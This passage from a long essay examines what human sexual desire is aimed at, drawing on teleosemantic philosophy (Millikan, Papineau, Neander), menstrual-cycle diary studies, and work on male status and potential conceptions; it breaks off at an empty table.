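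On the bonding view, sex on infertile days helped to keep couples together and their children alive. If so, the drive did not always need a fertile partner to succeed, and a couple on the pill may have everything that this part of the drive required. Millikan's theory therefore makes the aim of the drive depend on unsettled facts about prehistory.

Some philosophers think a drive's history doesn't settle what it is aimed at. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy being in that state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, because only that absence helped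 the kimu. Pietroski finds this hard to believe, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would eagerly join a pack of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle.

Millikan accepts that the kimu's brain state represents fewer snorf, its predators. Carolyn Price defends this by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red flowers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that wanting to watch a sunrise is reason enough, and that Price's account can't explain why a kimu would walk up to the flag. Contraception is rather like the flag, because it leaves in place what people have always sought but removes one of the things that made seeking it useful.

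Millikan's later work allows people a wider range of aims than it allows hoverflies. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) describes a desire as a representation whose function is to help bring about its own fulfilment. The paper allows this even for a desire that nobody has had before, such as a wish to climb Mount Everest backwards, because the general machinery that forms desires gives it that function. A couple's wish to have sex tonight without conceiving could get its function in the same way, even if no ancestor ever wished for it.

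### Papineau on whose fault it is

David Papineau starts from desires instead of perceptions. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993), he holds that a desire is satisfied by whatever effect its biological purpose is to produce. This seems to imply that every desire is for gene copies.

Papineau gives his clearest answer in *Teleosemantics* (2016), where he compares desires to organs. If the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen, the heart has still done its part, so its specific function is the most immediate thing it contributes, which is pumping. Similarly, a desire for water has done its part once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach then prevents the water from doing any good. Papineau lists sex, along with water and social esteem, as things desires can aim at. He says desires don't aim at survival and reproduction, because it is "not their fault" if those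 fail to follow.

Sexual desire easily passes this test when the woman is on the pill, because the absence of an egg isn't due to a failure of the desire. So on Papineau's theory, the couple got what the desire was for.

The test is harder to apply to bonding. Suppose a couple have sex and feel no closer. If desire leads to intercourse and a separate mechanism turns intercourse into attachment, the separate mechanism has failed, and bonding isn't part of what the desire is for. If a single mechanism produces both the desire and the attachment, it has failed at one of its functions. Biologists would have to find out whether the brain uses one mechanism or two. The answer also depends on how large a component we choose. Someone who treated the whole reproductive system as one component could say that its most immediate function is to produce a child.

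Papineau's theory can also accommodate something like Schopenhauer's deceived lover. Papineau supposes that selection might have given people a tendency to believe, against the evidence, that they won't be hurt in battle. A coward who believes this joins the fight and gets hurt, which is what he most wanted to avoid. The belief has had the effect that selection preserved it for, but only by frustrating his desire. A lover's conviction that one particular person will bring lasting happiness could work the same way. People might be prone to such convictions because they lead to children, but the lover would still want the happiness or the person, not a child.

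The chapter also considers two theories that leave evolution out, and both would favour the view that people want pleasure. On the first, a desire is for whatever makes it go away, and an orgasm usually makes sexual desire go away for a time, with or without a partner. On the second, a desire is for whatever makes people repeat the behaviour that led to it, as sexual pleasure does. Papineau has good objections to both. Against the first, eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and people stop wanting grapes they can't reach, so a desire can grow when it is satisfied and disappear when it isn't. Against the second, he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but has never come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. Sexual desire is also a counterexample to the first theory, because a bad cold can make it go away but isn't what the desire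 is for.

### Neander and what the drive can detect

On Neander's theory, the frog's visual state represents only something small, dark and moving, although such things were usually nutritious. The frog's eyes and brain respond to small dark moving things but can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured them for detecting nutrients. A frog can still make mistakes on this theory. One with a damaged thalamus, for example, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

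Neander's theory covers perception and not desire, so it applies to sex only through what people find arousing. If a man responds to certain features of a face and body, as Symons thought, his arousal represents those features, and he makes no mistake in being aroused by a woman on the pill. But if some part of the system responds to whether a partner can conceive or is affectionate, his arousal represents that too. A considerable advantage of the theory is that the answer depends more on experiments with present-day people than on guesses about prehistory.

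According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, philosophers have proposed more than a dozen solutions to the problem of the frog, and the consensus seems to be that none is convincing. Bergman suggests that some representations are indeterminate, so there may be no fact about whether the frog's state represents food or dark specks. Papineau thinks so too, at least for creatures without separate beliefs and desires.

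If an animal mates without any idea of what mating leads to, there may be no fact about whether its drive is for intercourse or for offspring. This may have been true of our distant ancestors. Bergman argues, however, that the indeterminacy need not extend to beliefs and desires, and people have both. They know what a condom does, and we can see how this knowledge affects what they do.

### Correcting course

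In the 1993 chapter, Papineau gives another reply to the objection about gene copies, one that hardly depends on history. People still want chocolate after they accept that eating more of it won't help pass on their genes. He suggests that the purpose specific to a desire is the result it leads us to pursue whether or not we believe that result will lead to anything further. People pursue sex even when they are sure it won't produce a child, so by this standard the desire is for sex.

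As a general test, an agent has a goal if, when it learns that it is about to miss the goal, it changes what it is doing so that it will reach it. Someone walking to a station to catch a train will turn round on hearing that the train leaves from a different station, while someone walking for exercise will keep going.

Papineau imagines "super-rationalists" who would pass this test for fitness. They have no short-term desires and always choose whatever seems most likely to pass on their genes. They would give up chocolate as soon as they learned it was only making them fat. He puts insects at the other extreme, because they run through fixed routines and hardly adjust them to new information. People are somewhere in between. They will look for a new shop if the old one has run out of chocolate, but they don't stop wanting chocolate when it no longer helps them pass on their genes.

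If a couple's condom splits and they hurry to a pharmacy for emergency contraception, they are correcting towards the goal of not conceiving. If the same couple see a doctor a few years later because they can't conceive, they are correcting towards having a child. The test gives opposite results because it measures what people are pursuing at the time. Those pursuits reflect the whole person, including their plans and finances, so the test can't directly show what sexual desire contributes.

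To learn about the desire itself, we would have to see whether it changes when the person's beliefs about conception change. Someone who wanted sex only to conceive should lose interest after a positive pregnancy test, and someone who wanted only closeness should lose interest on learning that their partner would leave in the morning and never call.

A failure to correct course is weaker evidence than a correction. People may fail to correct course because they don't know they are missing a goal, can't do anything about it, or care more about something else. A woman who badly wants a child may stay on the pill because she has just lost her job. The kimu at the red flag are also a less decisive case than Pietroski's story suggests, because they don't know what snorf are. A better experiment would be to teach them and then plant the flag again.

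The course-correction test and the historical theories differ over Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of Davidson produced by a freak collision of particles, with no ancestors and no past. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, Swampman has no desires, because nothing about it has a history of selection. But if it found it was heading to the wrong station, it would turn round just as Davidson would, so by the test it has his goals. The test therefore fits what "goal" has meant so far. The historical theories better describe what a desire is supposed to achieve, which is closer to its function.

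### Executing instructions and playing to win

Cosmides and Tooby contrasted adaptation executors with fitness pursuers, and one objection is that an agent can be both. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executed instructions, but it also played to win. Its instructions explain how it chose its moves, and the goal of winning explains why it chose those moves over others. Similarly, people might pursue fitness by executing their adaptations. Someone who holds this view can say that people who use contraception are like a chess program that is still trying to win but has misjudged its chances in an unfamiliar position.

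The objection is right that executing instructions is compatible with pursuing a goal. So the fact that people run evolved mechanisms doesn't show that they lack the goal of having children. The ability to plan a family presumably comes from evolved mechanisms too.

It doesn't follow that people pursue fitness. A chess program estimates how good each position is for winning and chooses its moves accordingly. If it can capture a queen but calculates that doing so would let its opponent checkmate it on the next move, it will leave the queen alone. Capturing pieces is normally good for winning, and the program avoids captures that aren't. People do not usually treat sex like this, since they go on having it when they know that it won't lead to conception.

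A couple on the pill haven't misjudged their situation either, since they generally know what the pill does and take it for that reason. Symons's complaint also applies to the claim that every choice, including a deliberately childless life, is an attempt to maximize fitness based on poor estimates, because no behaviour could count against it.

The course-correction test would also show if a program had the wrong goal. A chess program that only counts the value of captured pieces would take a queen even when doing so lost the game. It might still play well against beginners, since captures usually lead to wins, and an observer could think it was playing to win.

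### Four imaginary people

The readings are easier to compare if we ask what each would lead someone to do. The table shows what four hypothetical people would choose if they acted consistently on what they want from sex. All four know how conception works and can get contraceptives, fertility treatment and pornography. One wants only pleasure, another only a bond with a partner, another only a child to raise, and the last wants some of each.

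| What the person wants | Sex with contraception | Sex when conception is impossible | IVF | Solitary substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, and a good enough one would replace a partner |
| A bond | Yes, with the partner | Yes, with the partner | Only if a child would bring the couple closer | No |
| Offspring | No, unless it helps to keep a future co-parent | No, with the same exception | Yes, if sex hasn't worked | No |
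| A mixture | Yes, when a child would be unwelcome | Yes | Yes, if the wish for a child is strong enough | Sometimes, but not as a full replacement |

Questions about what the sex drive is aimed at have almost the same answers for sex with contraception as for sex when conception is impossible. Contraception mainly lets couples choose when to be infertile. Couples have long had sex late in pregnancy and after menopause, so contraception adds less new evidence about desire than we might expect from something so modern.

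The person who wants pleasure and the person who wants a bond also give the same answer in both columns. We have to look at solitary substitutes to tell them apart. IVF is the most useful case for identifying the person who wants offspring.

Many real people would say yes in every column at some time in their lives, and only the mixture fits that. This suggests that most people want several things from sex and family life, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a mixture can fit nearly any behaviour if we adjust how much of each thing it contains. The table also can't show how the mixture is organized. A person would make the same choices if one drive were aimed at pleasure, closeness and children together, or if the sex drive had nothing to do with children and the desire for them were separate, as Sotala believes.

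### How much contraception should change our minds

We can put rough numbers on the strength of this evidence. Suppose we want to know whether a particular person *mainly* wants pleasure, a bond or offspring, and we start by giving each possibility a probability of one third. When we learn something about the person, we multiply each possibility's starting probability by its likelihood, which is how probable the new evidence would be if that possibility were true. We then divide each of the three products by their sum, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

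The likelihoods below are invented for illustration. A person who mainly wants pleasure or a bond is very likely to use contraception at some time, so both get 0.9. A person who mainly wants children may also use it for a few years, to finish a degree or to space births, but has less reason to have sex in the meantime, and gets 0.5. The probability that the person mainly wants offspring is then:

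*(1/3 × 0.5) ÷ (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22*

The other two are about 0.39 each. If the person deliberately avoids ever having children, the likelihood for offspring should be much lower, say 0.05. The last row of the next table concerns someone who used contraception for some years and later had IVF. It assumes that the likelihood of IVF is 0.05 for pleasure, 0.2 for a bond and 0.9 for offspring, whether or not the person used contraception before.

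| What we learn | Likelihoods: pleasure, bond, offspring | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary contraception | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |
| Lifelong avoidance of children | 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.03 |
| Temporary contraception, then IVF | 0.045, 0.18, 0.45 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.67 |

Spacing births is weak evidence of what a person mainly wants. It lowers the probability that offspring are the main goal from a third to a bit over a fifth, and a later course of IVF is much stronger evidence that they are. Avoiding children for life nearly rules out offspring as the main goal, but only for the people who do so. We can't apply this result to a couple with three children unless we already know that everyone wants the same thing.

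Someone might argue that 0.5 is too high, because a person who mainly wanted children would abstain until the time was right. If we lower the figure to 0.1, temporary contraception leaves a probability of only 0.05 that the drive is aimed at offspring. But 0.1 seems too low, because a person who hopes to raise children with someone has good reasons not to refuse sex for five years. It would be reasonable if the question were whether a person has sex *only* to conceive.

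Pleasure and a bond remain equally probable as aims in the first two rows because they predict contraception equally well, and studying more couples on the pill would not change that. Separating them takes evidence that one predicts better than the other. Suppose someone goes to a lot of trouble to find a partner although they could easily get pleasure alone, and that this has a likelihood of 0.3 if they mainly want pleasure and 0.9 if they mainly want a bond. If these were the only possibilities and we began with even odds, the probability of a bond would rise to 0.75. It would rise less if sex with a partner is much more pleasant, since someone who mainly wanted pleasure would then be more likely to go to the same trouble.

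## What sexual desire responds to

If sexual desire depends on whether conception is possible, a woman's desire should change every month, because the chance of conceiving rises for a few days up to ovulation and then disappears. When researchers ask women to rate their desire every day, the ratings do follow the chance of conceiving, by a small amount. But a woman's hormones change at the same time, and desire could follow the hormones whether or not she wants a child.

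### Hormones as a sign of fertility

The fertile days of a cycle end on the day of ovulation. During those days, the follicle containing the ripening egg produces more and more estradiol, the main form of estrogen. After ovulation, the remains of the follicle also produce large amounts of progesterone. High estradiol with low progesterone therefore indicates a good chance of conceiving, and high progesterone means the chance has passed for this cycle.

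Roney (2023), in *Hormones and Human Mating*, proposes that the brain uses estradiol and progesterone together as a signal of fertility. Selection could make a behaviour more common on fertile days by having estradiol promote it and progesterone suppress it, or less common by reversing the two effects. Both seem to have happened in most female mammals, which mate most and eat least when they can conceive. Females without ovaries eat less when researchers give them estradiol, and progesterone restores their appetite.

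Comparing species makes the idea more convincing. In sheep, cows and pigs, progesterone is high when the female can't conceive, and it suppresses mating. In rats and mice, it peaks shortly before ovulation, when the female can conceive, and it promotes mating. Roney (2015) explains in *An Evolutionary Functional Analysis of the Hormonal Predictors of Women’s Sexual Motivation* that the standard way to make a female rat without ovaries receptive is to inject estradiol about two days beforehand and progesterone a few hours beforehand. Progesterone has opposite effects in cows and rats, but in both it concentrates mating on the fertile days. This is good evidence that selection tied female desire to fertility in these animals, and it doesn't require them to want offspring.

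Women differ from cows and rats because their desire lasts all month. The diary studies can show whether any of the old tie remains.

### Diaries and apps

Roney and Simmons asked 43 undergraduates who were not using hormonal contraception to give saliva samples and answer questions every day, in most cases for two full menstrual cycles. The students rated how much they had desired sexual contact on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.74 on fertile days and 3.48 on other days. Measured from the bottom of the scale, which is 1, desire on infertile days was about nine-tenths of what it was on fertile days.

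Desire was higher two days after a rise in estradiol and lower after a rise in progesterone, while testosterone made no detectable difference. The rise in progesterone accounted statistically for the fall in desire after ovulation, and estradiol did not, although Roney had expected estradiol to matter most and progesterone to have no consistent effect. Contrary to another of Roney's predictions, there was no sign that each woman felt more desire in whichever of her two cycles had more estradiol.

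Desire varied more with the day of the week than with the chance of conceiving. It was 0.40 points higher on Fridays and Saturdays than on other days, and 0.26 points higher on fertile days. The odds of having sex were about three times as high at the weekend, but sex did not peak around ovulation.

A sample of 43 students is small, and researchers have had trouble repeating this field's early results. To get more reliable results, Arslan, Schilling and colleagues (2018) published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data for *Using 26,000 diary entries to show ovulatory changes in sexual desire*. They then gathered diaries from 1,054 women with male partners, of whom 429 were cycling naturally and most of the others used hormonal contraceptives. Women on hormonal contraceptives usually still bleed every month but don't ovulate, so the researchers could use them as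 a comparison group by counting back from their next bleed to the days that would have been fertile.

In naturally cycling women, desire for the partner rose by an estimated 0.31 points, from a baseline of about 3.5, between a day when conception was impossible and a day inside the fertile window. Their interest in other men, measured on a scale that covered fantasies and flirting, rose by 0.27 points, and they also felt more sexually desirable. Women on hormonal contraceptives showed none of these rises, and their desire for their partners fell by a negligible 0.08 points between the equivalent days.

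Several predictions failed. On fertile days, women did not dress differently or initiate sex significantly more often, and in the planned analysis they did not have significantly more sex. An influential theory held that women with unattractive partners would be most drawn to other men when fertile, because another man might provide better genes for a child. Arslan and colleagues found no convincing evidence of this, even in their full sample. Of the theories in this literature, this one comes closest to attributing a reproductive strategy to female desire, so the result counts against the more elaborate versions of the view that desire is aimed at reproduction.

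*Ovulatory cycle shifts in human motivational prioritisation of sex and food* (Schleifenbaum, Stern and colleagues, 2024), a later diary study by some of the same researchers, compared 209 naturally cycling women with 181 on hormonal contraception over 40 days. The women answered most questions on a five-point scale. The table gives the estimated change from a day with no chance of being fertile to a certainly fertile day, or to the equivalent day for a woman on hormonal contraception.

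| What women reported | Naturally cycling | Hormonal contraception | Clear difference between the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in sex in general | +0.51 | −0.22 | Yes |
| Desire for the partner | +0.38 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Desire for other men | +0.12 | +0.01 | No |
| Interest in masturbating | +0.26 | −0.11 | No |
| Initiating sex with the partner | +0.33 | −0.26 | Yes |
| Eating a lot | −0.28 | +0.10 | Yes |

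The fall in eating makes it less likely that women simply felt livelier and wanted more of everything around ovulation. *Motivation and reward processing across sex/gender and the menstrual cycle* provides some further experimental evidence. Women near ovulation responded slightly less to financial incentives than women earlier in the cycle, although they showed more vigour overall. The groups were small, and wanting money is very different from wanting sex.

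As in the earlier studies, couples did not clearly have sex more often. How often they have sex depends on two people and their schedules, so a slight change in one person's desire may have little effect on it. An effect does appear with enough data. Gangestad and Dinh report that *Daily, weekly, seasonal and menstrual cycles in women’s mood*, by Pierson, Althoff and colleagues, used records from about 3 million women and found that they were 3 to 5 percent more likely to have sex around ovulation than in the middle of the phase after it. For a woman who has sex on 20 percent of days in that later phase, this would mean about 21 percent around ovulation.

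A recent study suggests that the fall in libido after ovulation is easier to detect than the rise before it. In *Menstrual cycle variations in stress vulnerability and sociability relate to mental health*, Pletzer, Hausinger and colleagues (2026) followed 68 women for 75 days and asked them to rate their libido from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.25 midway through the first part of the cycle, 2.42 around ovulation, 2.11 about a week later and 1.95 around menstruation. The average around ovulation was significantly higher than the two later ones, but not significantly higher than the first. The amount of change varied a good deal between women.

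Roney also reports that Righetti and colleagues found no link between either hormone and general sexual desire in 2020, though they measured hormones in urine, which reflects a longer and more variable period than saliva does. In *Longitudinal associations between women's cycle characteristics and sexual motivation* (2024), Mengelkoch, Cunningham and colleagues studied 16,327 users of a cycle-tracking app. Women with shorter and more regular cycles, which go with a higher chance of conceiving, had more sexual motivation, but the correlation was only 0.04, so cycle length or regularity accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the differences in sexual motivation between women.

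The evidence best supports a small mid-cycle rise in desire. On days when a woman can't conceive, she still has most of the desire she would have on days when she can. That fits the view that human sex has functions besides conception.

### Condoms and the pill

Women's desire increases a little at mid-cycle, when sex could produce a child. The most plausible explanation is that ancestral women who responded this way had more children, or wasted less time and energy on infertile sex. The increase is therefore evidence that part of the drive has a reproductive function, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone who feels it has conception as a goal.

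We can separate the effect of intending not to conceive from the effect of ovulation by looking at women who use contraception that doesn't change their hormones. About two-thirds of the naturally cycling women in the study by Arslan and colleagues relied on condoms or another barrier. Like the women on the pill, they were trying not to conceive, but they still ovulated and showed the mid-cycle rise in desire, while the women on the pill did neither.

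Sexual desire works like a street lamp with a light sensor. Engineers built the lamp to help people see, but it responds to the light level. It comes on at dusk even if the road is closed and nobody needs the light, and it goes off at midnight if someone shines a torch at the sensor. A condom is like the closed road, because it removes the usual benefit without changing the signals desire responds to, while the pill is like the torch, because it changes the signals themselves.

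Condoms sometimes fail, so even these women were more likely to conceive on fertile days. But that would give a woman who is trying not to conceive a reason to want sex less on those days. Researchers have also found that women with an intrauterine device or a tubal ligation, who had almost no chance of conceiving on any day, had intercourse more often around ovulation.

Women's intentions do seem to make some difference. When Arslan and colleagues excluded women who were trying to get pregnant, the mid-cycle rise in desire for the partner shrank but did not disappear. The rise also seemed stronger in women who used no contraception, and weaker or absent in those who avoided pregnancy by tracking their fertile days. These two groups contained only 67 and 53 women, so chance could explain the pattern. If it is real, wanting a child can increase sexual desire on fertile days, and wanting to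 avoid one can reduce it. We would expect this if the desire for children is separate from the desire for sex but can strengthen or restrain it.

Figures from Schleifenbaum and colleagues do not support the idea that sexual desire depends on the prospect of a child. If it did, women on the pill should have low desire all month, since they know they are very unlikely to conceive. But on infertile days, excluding menstruation and the days just before it, women on hormonal contraception rated their general interest in sex 0.41 points higher than naturally cycling women did. On fertile days, naturally cycling women rated theirs about 0.32 points higher.

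We shouldn't conclude that the pill increases desire, because the women taking it were about two years younger on average and had been with their partners for about 11 months less. Women whose desire drops on the pill may also be more likely to stop taking it, which would leave fewer of them among the users in the sample. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and Arslan and colleagues mention one in which hormonal contraceptives affected desire by about as much as the menstrual cycle does.

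*Longitudinal changes in sexual desire and attraction among women* (2024) surveyed 1,596 women who had recently stopped hormonal contraception and started using Natural Cycles, a fertility-tracking app. Over three months, both their desire and their attraction to their partners increased on average. Desire rose as their cycles returned and kept rising afterwards. The recovery of their own hormones could explain this. But some of the women may have stopped because they wanted a baby, and only 550 answered the second survey, so the result can't show that hormones were the whole cause.

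### Nursing, menopause and old age

A woman's hormone levels vary more over her life than within a month. Women typically feel less desire while breastfeeding, when many don't ovulate, and again after menopause. Roney suggests that low hormone levels signal to the brain that another task, such as looking after an infant, is more urgent than mating.

Both changes could have causes other than hormones. A new mother may want sex less because she is tired, and a woman past menopause knows that she can no longer conceive. The evidence on menopause helps separate the effect of hormones from the effect of this knowledge. Hormone treatment partly restores desire, although it does not restore fertility and the women taking it presumably know this. In studies that followed women through menopause, changes in sexual functioning were associated with changes in estradiol, but not in testosterone and similar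 hormones.

In an experiment that Roney describes, Schmidt and colleagues used drugs to suppress the ovarian hormones of healthy premenopausal women. Over eight weeks, the women reported a large decline in sexual functioning. Four weeks of replacement estradiol or progesterone did not fully restore it, though estradiol showed a trend toward improvement. So a woman's desire may depend on some minimum level of these hormones, even though their monthly changes have only a slight effect.

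The link seems to weaken later in life. *Sex Differences in Sexual Motivation Among U.S. Residents 57–85 Years of Age* found that neither estradiol nor progesterone was related to how inclined older people were to seek sex. In men, higher testosterone went with a slightly stronger inclination. Roney suggests that sex after menopause could still have helped a woman maintain a bond with a man who invested in her descendants.

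### What men respond to

Although men have no monthly cycle of fertility, a man whose desire was aimed at conceiving with his partner would do best to want her most on her fertile days. Roney reports that men initiate sex about equally often throughout their partners' cycles.

One reason may be that they can't tell which days are fertile. In some studies, raters found women's voices, faces or body odour slightly more attractive in the fertile window. But these changes are too small and unreliable to act on. Havlíček and colleagues found that odour varied much more between women than over one woman's cycle, so some women smelled better on their infertile days than others did on their fertile ones.

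Even a man who knew one woman's scent very well could misjudge when she was fertile. Roney points out that estradiol levels differ from cycle to cycle. If attractiveness follows estradiol, a woman may be more attractive a week after ovulation in a high-estradiol month than on a fertile day in a low-estradiol month. The evidence that attractiveness follows estradiol is mixed. One study found that lap dancers' tips closely followed the usual estradiol curve over the cycle, but a larger study that photographed women weekly found no link between estradiol and facial attractiveness.

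This fits Symons's account, in which men respond to visible features that used to go with fertility in general. Such features can help a man choose between partners, but they are hardly any use for telling which days a partner is fertile. It also fits the bonding view, since in some versions a man who could see when his partner was fertile would have less reason to stay with her the rest of the time.

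### An inner push or an outside pull

Researchers who agree that sexual desire rises mid-cycle disagree about how desire works. On the older view, which goes back to Freud, sexual desire is a drive like hunger. It builds up inside a person, pushes them to act on it, and goes away once they do. On the incentive view, desire instead begins when people meet or think of something attractive, and their internal state determines how strongly it attracts them. Gangestad and Dinh, who favour the incentive view, describe the difference as one between a push and a pull.

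On the drive view, someone who hasn't wanted sex for months has a low drive. On the incentive view, they may just not have encountered anything that would arouse them, and this could change sooner than they expect.

The drive view is close to the pleasure reading, since any orgasm would relieve the pressure. If desire begins with an attraction to someone, it is already directed at another person. Indiscriminate desire would also have served reproduction poorly. Gangestad and Dinh credit Symons with the argument that a female's choice of mate affects the quality of her offspring, so selection should have made her desire depend on who the male is.

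The diaries contain some support for a push. Arslan and colleagues found that desire for the partner and desire for other men rose by similar amounts. The rise was larger on questions that did not require anyone to be present, such as whether a woman had sexual fantasies. Schleifenbaum and colleagues looked at single questions and found that women's interest in sex with their partner rose by 0.51 points, but their attraction to him rose by only 0.25. If hormones worked by making the partner more attractive, we might expect attraction to rise at least as much as interest in sex. But this analysis was exploratory, and a supporter of the incentive view can reply that hormones strengthen many attractions at once, including attraction to imagined people.

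The weekend effect is easier to explain if desire responds to people and circumstances than if it builds up from within. Women are no more fertile on Saturdays, and a pressure that built up steadily would not vary with the day of the week. At weekends, people have more time, are less tired and are more likely to be with someone they want. But tiredness could also dampen an internal drive, so the weekend effect doesn't settle which explanation is right.

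Roney combines the two views by proposing that women's desire has separate hormonal and social inputs that add together. The hormonal input raises desire when conception is possible. The social input responds to things like a new relationship or one partner being more committed than the other, and it works on any day of the month. Roney thinks that the social input evolved to help people start and keep relationships, and that in many situations it affects desire more than hormones do.

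If this is right, the drive has parts with different functions. The hormonal part is what remains of an old mechanism for conceiving, and the social part supports the bonding view. The proposal also explains why the pill has so little effect on whether people want sex. The pill removes the monthly rise but doesn't change anything to do with the partner.

### Wanting sex before having it

Nearly everyone feels sexual desire before they have sex. It appears around puberty, after more than a decade without such interest, and teenagers often want sex years before they have any. Some have intense crushes before they have a clear idea of what sex involves. If people wanted sex only because they had learned that it was pleasant, they would start wanting it only after coming across it by accident and enjoying it, and the desire would grow gradually. People also commonly go on wanting sex after a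 disappointing first time, when learning from that experience alone would have put them off.

So the pleasure of intercourse can't be what first creates the desire for it. Butler argued, about honour, that a desire has to exist before its satisfaction can please anyone, and this seems to apply literally here.

Defenders of the pleasure reading can reasonably reply that teenagers could want sex before having it because they expect to enjoy it. Many masturbate before they have a partner, and they hear from friends, films and the internet that sex is very enjoyable. This expectation explains some of their curiosity, but it doesn't explain a crush, which is a desire for one particular person, or why most people strongly prefer men or women before they have had sex with either.

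Some unusual medical histories show how little that preference depends on upbringing. Roney describes people with XY chromosomes who had the usual male hormone exposure before birth but were raised as girls. Some had lost the penis in a surgical accident in infancy, and others were born with an abdominal condition that malforms it. In published studies, researchers asked seven of them after puberty whom they were attracted to, and all seven were attracted mainly or only to women. Seven is a small number, and parents who knew the history may have treated these children differently from other girls, but their upbringing still strongly encouraged them to be interested in boys.

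Hormones before birth don't fully explain whom people are attracted to either. Women with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a condition that can greatly raise exposure to male hormones in the womb, are more likely than other women to be attracted to women, but most are attracted to men. The full cause is unknown, but much of it acts before a person has any sexual experience to learn from. Natural selection seems to have made people attracted to a certain kind of person, which is more specific than liking a sensation.

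Learning still matters. People have to learn how to have sex, and culture affects what they find exciting and what they are willing to do. Severe abuse can change a person's desires for a long time. People can also come to want pleasure from sex, though it could not have been the first thing they wanted from it.

People who are attracted only to their own sex are a good test of the idea that desire is aimed at offspring. They know from the start that sex with the partners they want can't lead to conception, even without contraception. Their desire is no weaker, and it leads to the same crushes and lasting attachments as anyone else's. Many also want children, and go to a clinic or an adoption agency for them. That would be hard to understand if wanting sex and wanting children were a single desire.

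## Whether contraception is what separated sex from children

If contraception diverts a drive that leads to reproduction, people who behave as they do now would have many more children without contraceptives. No one can test this by removing contraceptives from a modern country, so Pérusse surveyed men in Quebec about their sex lives and estimated how many pregnancies would have followed if nothing had prevented them.

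In most social species, and in many past human societies, high-ranking males have had more offspring than other males. According to Kanazawa (2003), *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, Daniel Vining pointed out in 1986 that this no longer seemed to hold in rich countries. Prominent men in *Who's Who* had no more children than the average for people born around the same time. Critics took this as a sign that evolution could not explain modern behaviour. Pérusse tried to resolve the puzzle by arguing that status still brings men more sex, but contraception and monogamy stop the extra sex from producing extra children.

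### The men in Quebec

Pérusse studied 433 white men, all native French speakers whose families had been in Quebec for at least two generations. He compared each man's social status with his number of biological children and with his potential conceptions, an estimate of how many pregnancies the man would have caused without contraception.

Once Pérusse allowed for age, status had no correlation with the number of children (0.00). Its correlation with potential conceptions was 0.16 across the sample and 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse reports in the abstract that status explained "as much as 62%" of the variance in potential fertility.

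Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so 0.16 corresponds to less than 3 percent and 0.63 to about 40 percent. Explaining 62 percent would require a correlation of about 0.79, so the 62 percent figure must come from a narrower group of men. Kanazawa notes that some of Pérusse's subgroups contained only 8 or 14 men. Among eight men, two unrelated traits will show a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The highest correlation from many small groups will therefore usually be large, even if the traits are unrelated. The correlation of 0.16 is a much better summary of what Pérusse found.

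### Estimating pregnancies that didn't happen

Kanazawa gives the formula for potential conceptions. If *p* is the chance that one act of intercourse leads to conception, then (1 − *p*) is the chance that it doesn't, and multiplying this by itself once for every act gives the chance that none of them does. For each partner we subtract the result from 1, and then we add up the partners:

*potential conceptions = sum over all partners of [1 − (1 − p)^(acts with that partner)]*

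The table applies this to three imaginary men over one year, with *p* set at 3 percent. That value reproduces an example Kanazawa takes from the psychologist Jeffry Simpson.

| Partners in the year | Acts with each | Potential conceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 0.95 |
| One | 200 | 1.00 |
| Three | 60, 10 and 2 | 0.84 + 0.26 + 0.06 = 1.16 |

The second man has twice as much sex as the first but fathers almost no additional children, because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again. The third man has less sex than either but fathers more children, because each new partner could become pregnant.

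The calculation assumes that every act carries the same chance of conception, that every partner is fertile at the start of the year, and that no other man gets her pregnant first. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing one man with another. Pérusse blamed contraception and monogamy together, but a faithful husband who has sex twice a week is already close to the limit of one conception a year, whatever his status. Removing contraception alone would therefore do little to help high-status husbands have more children than other husbands, because they would also need more partners.

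A more serious problem is that the formula removes contraception but leaves everyone's sex life unchanged. The third man's two casual partners might well have turned him down if they had no protection from pregnancy, and he might have been more careful himself. Potential conceptions are a sensibly weighted measure of how much sex men have and with how many women. They can't predict how many children the same men would father without contraceptives, because people would then behave differently.

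### Later surveys

Kanazawa repeated the test with better data. He criticized Pérusse for recruiting his participants through the acquaintances of students at two universities, and for relying on simple correlations that other differences between the men could explain. Kanazawa used seven General Social Surveys from between 1988 and 1996, which interviewed representative samples of American adults.

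Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more female partners since age eighteen and more frequent sex in the past year, after Kanazawa allowed for age, race, religion and whether they were married. They were no more likely to have paid for sex. Among unmarried women, income made no difference to the number of partners. These results support Pérusse's claim that status brings men more sex, but the effect is small. Among unmarried men, an income one standard deviation higher went with about 0.09 standard deviations more partners over five years.

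Using a larger set of surveys, Kanazawa also found that men with higher incomes had very slightly fewer children, with a correlation of −0.02. He argues that wealthy men don't find a way round contraception because male brains evolved without it and have difficulty comprehending it. This seems wrong as a description of men, who buy condoms and have vasectomies for reasons they can explain.

Since then, the puzzle that Pérusse set out to solve has partly disappeared. Censuses and surveys seldom record how many children a man has fathered, so much of what researchers believed about status and family size came from data on women. Fieder and Huber, in *The effects of sex and childlessness*, used Swedish population registers, which do record it, to study 7,000 men and 7,000 women aged 45 to 55. Men with higher incomes had more children. Nearly all of the difference came from men who had none,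 as the percentages without children show:

| Income group | Childless men | Childless women |
|---|---|---|
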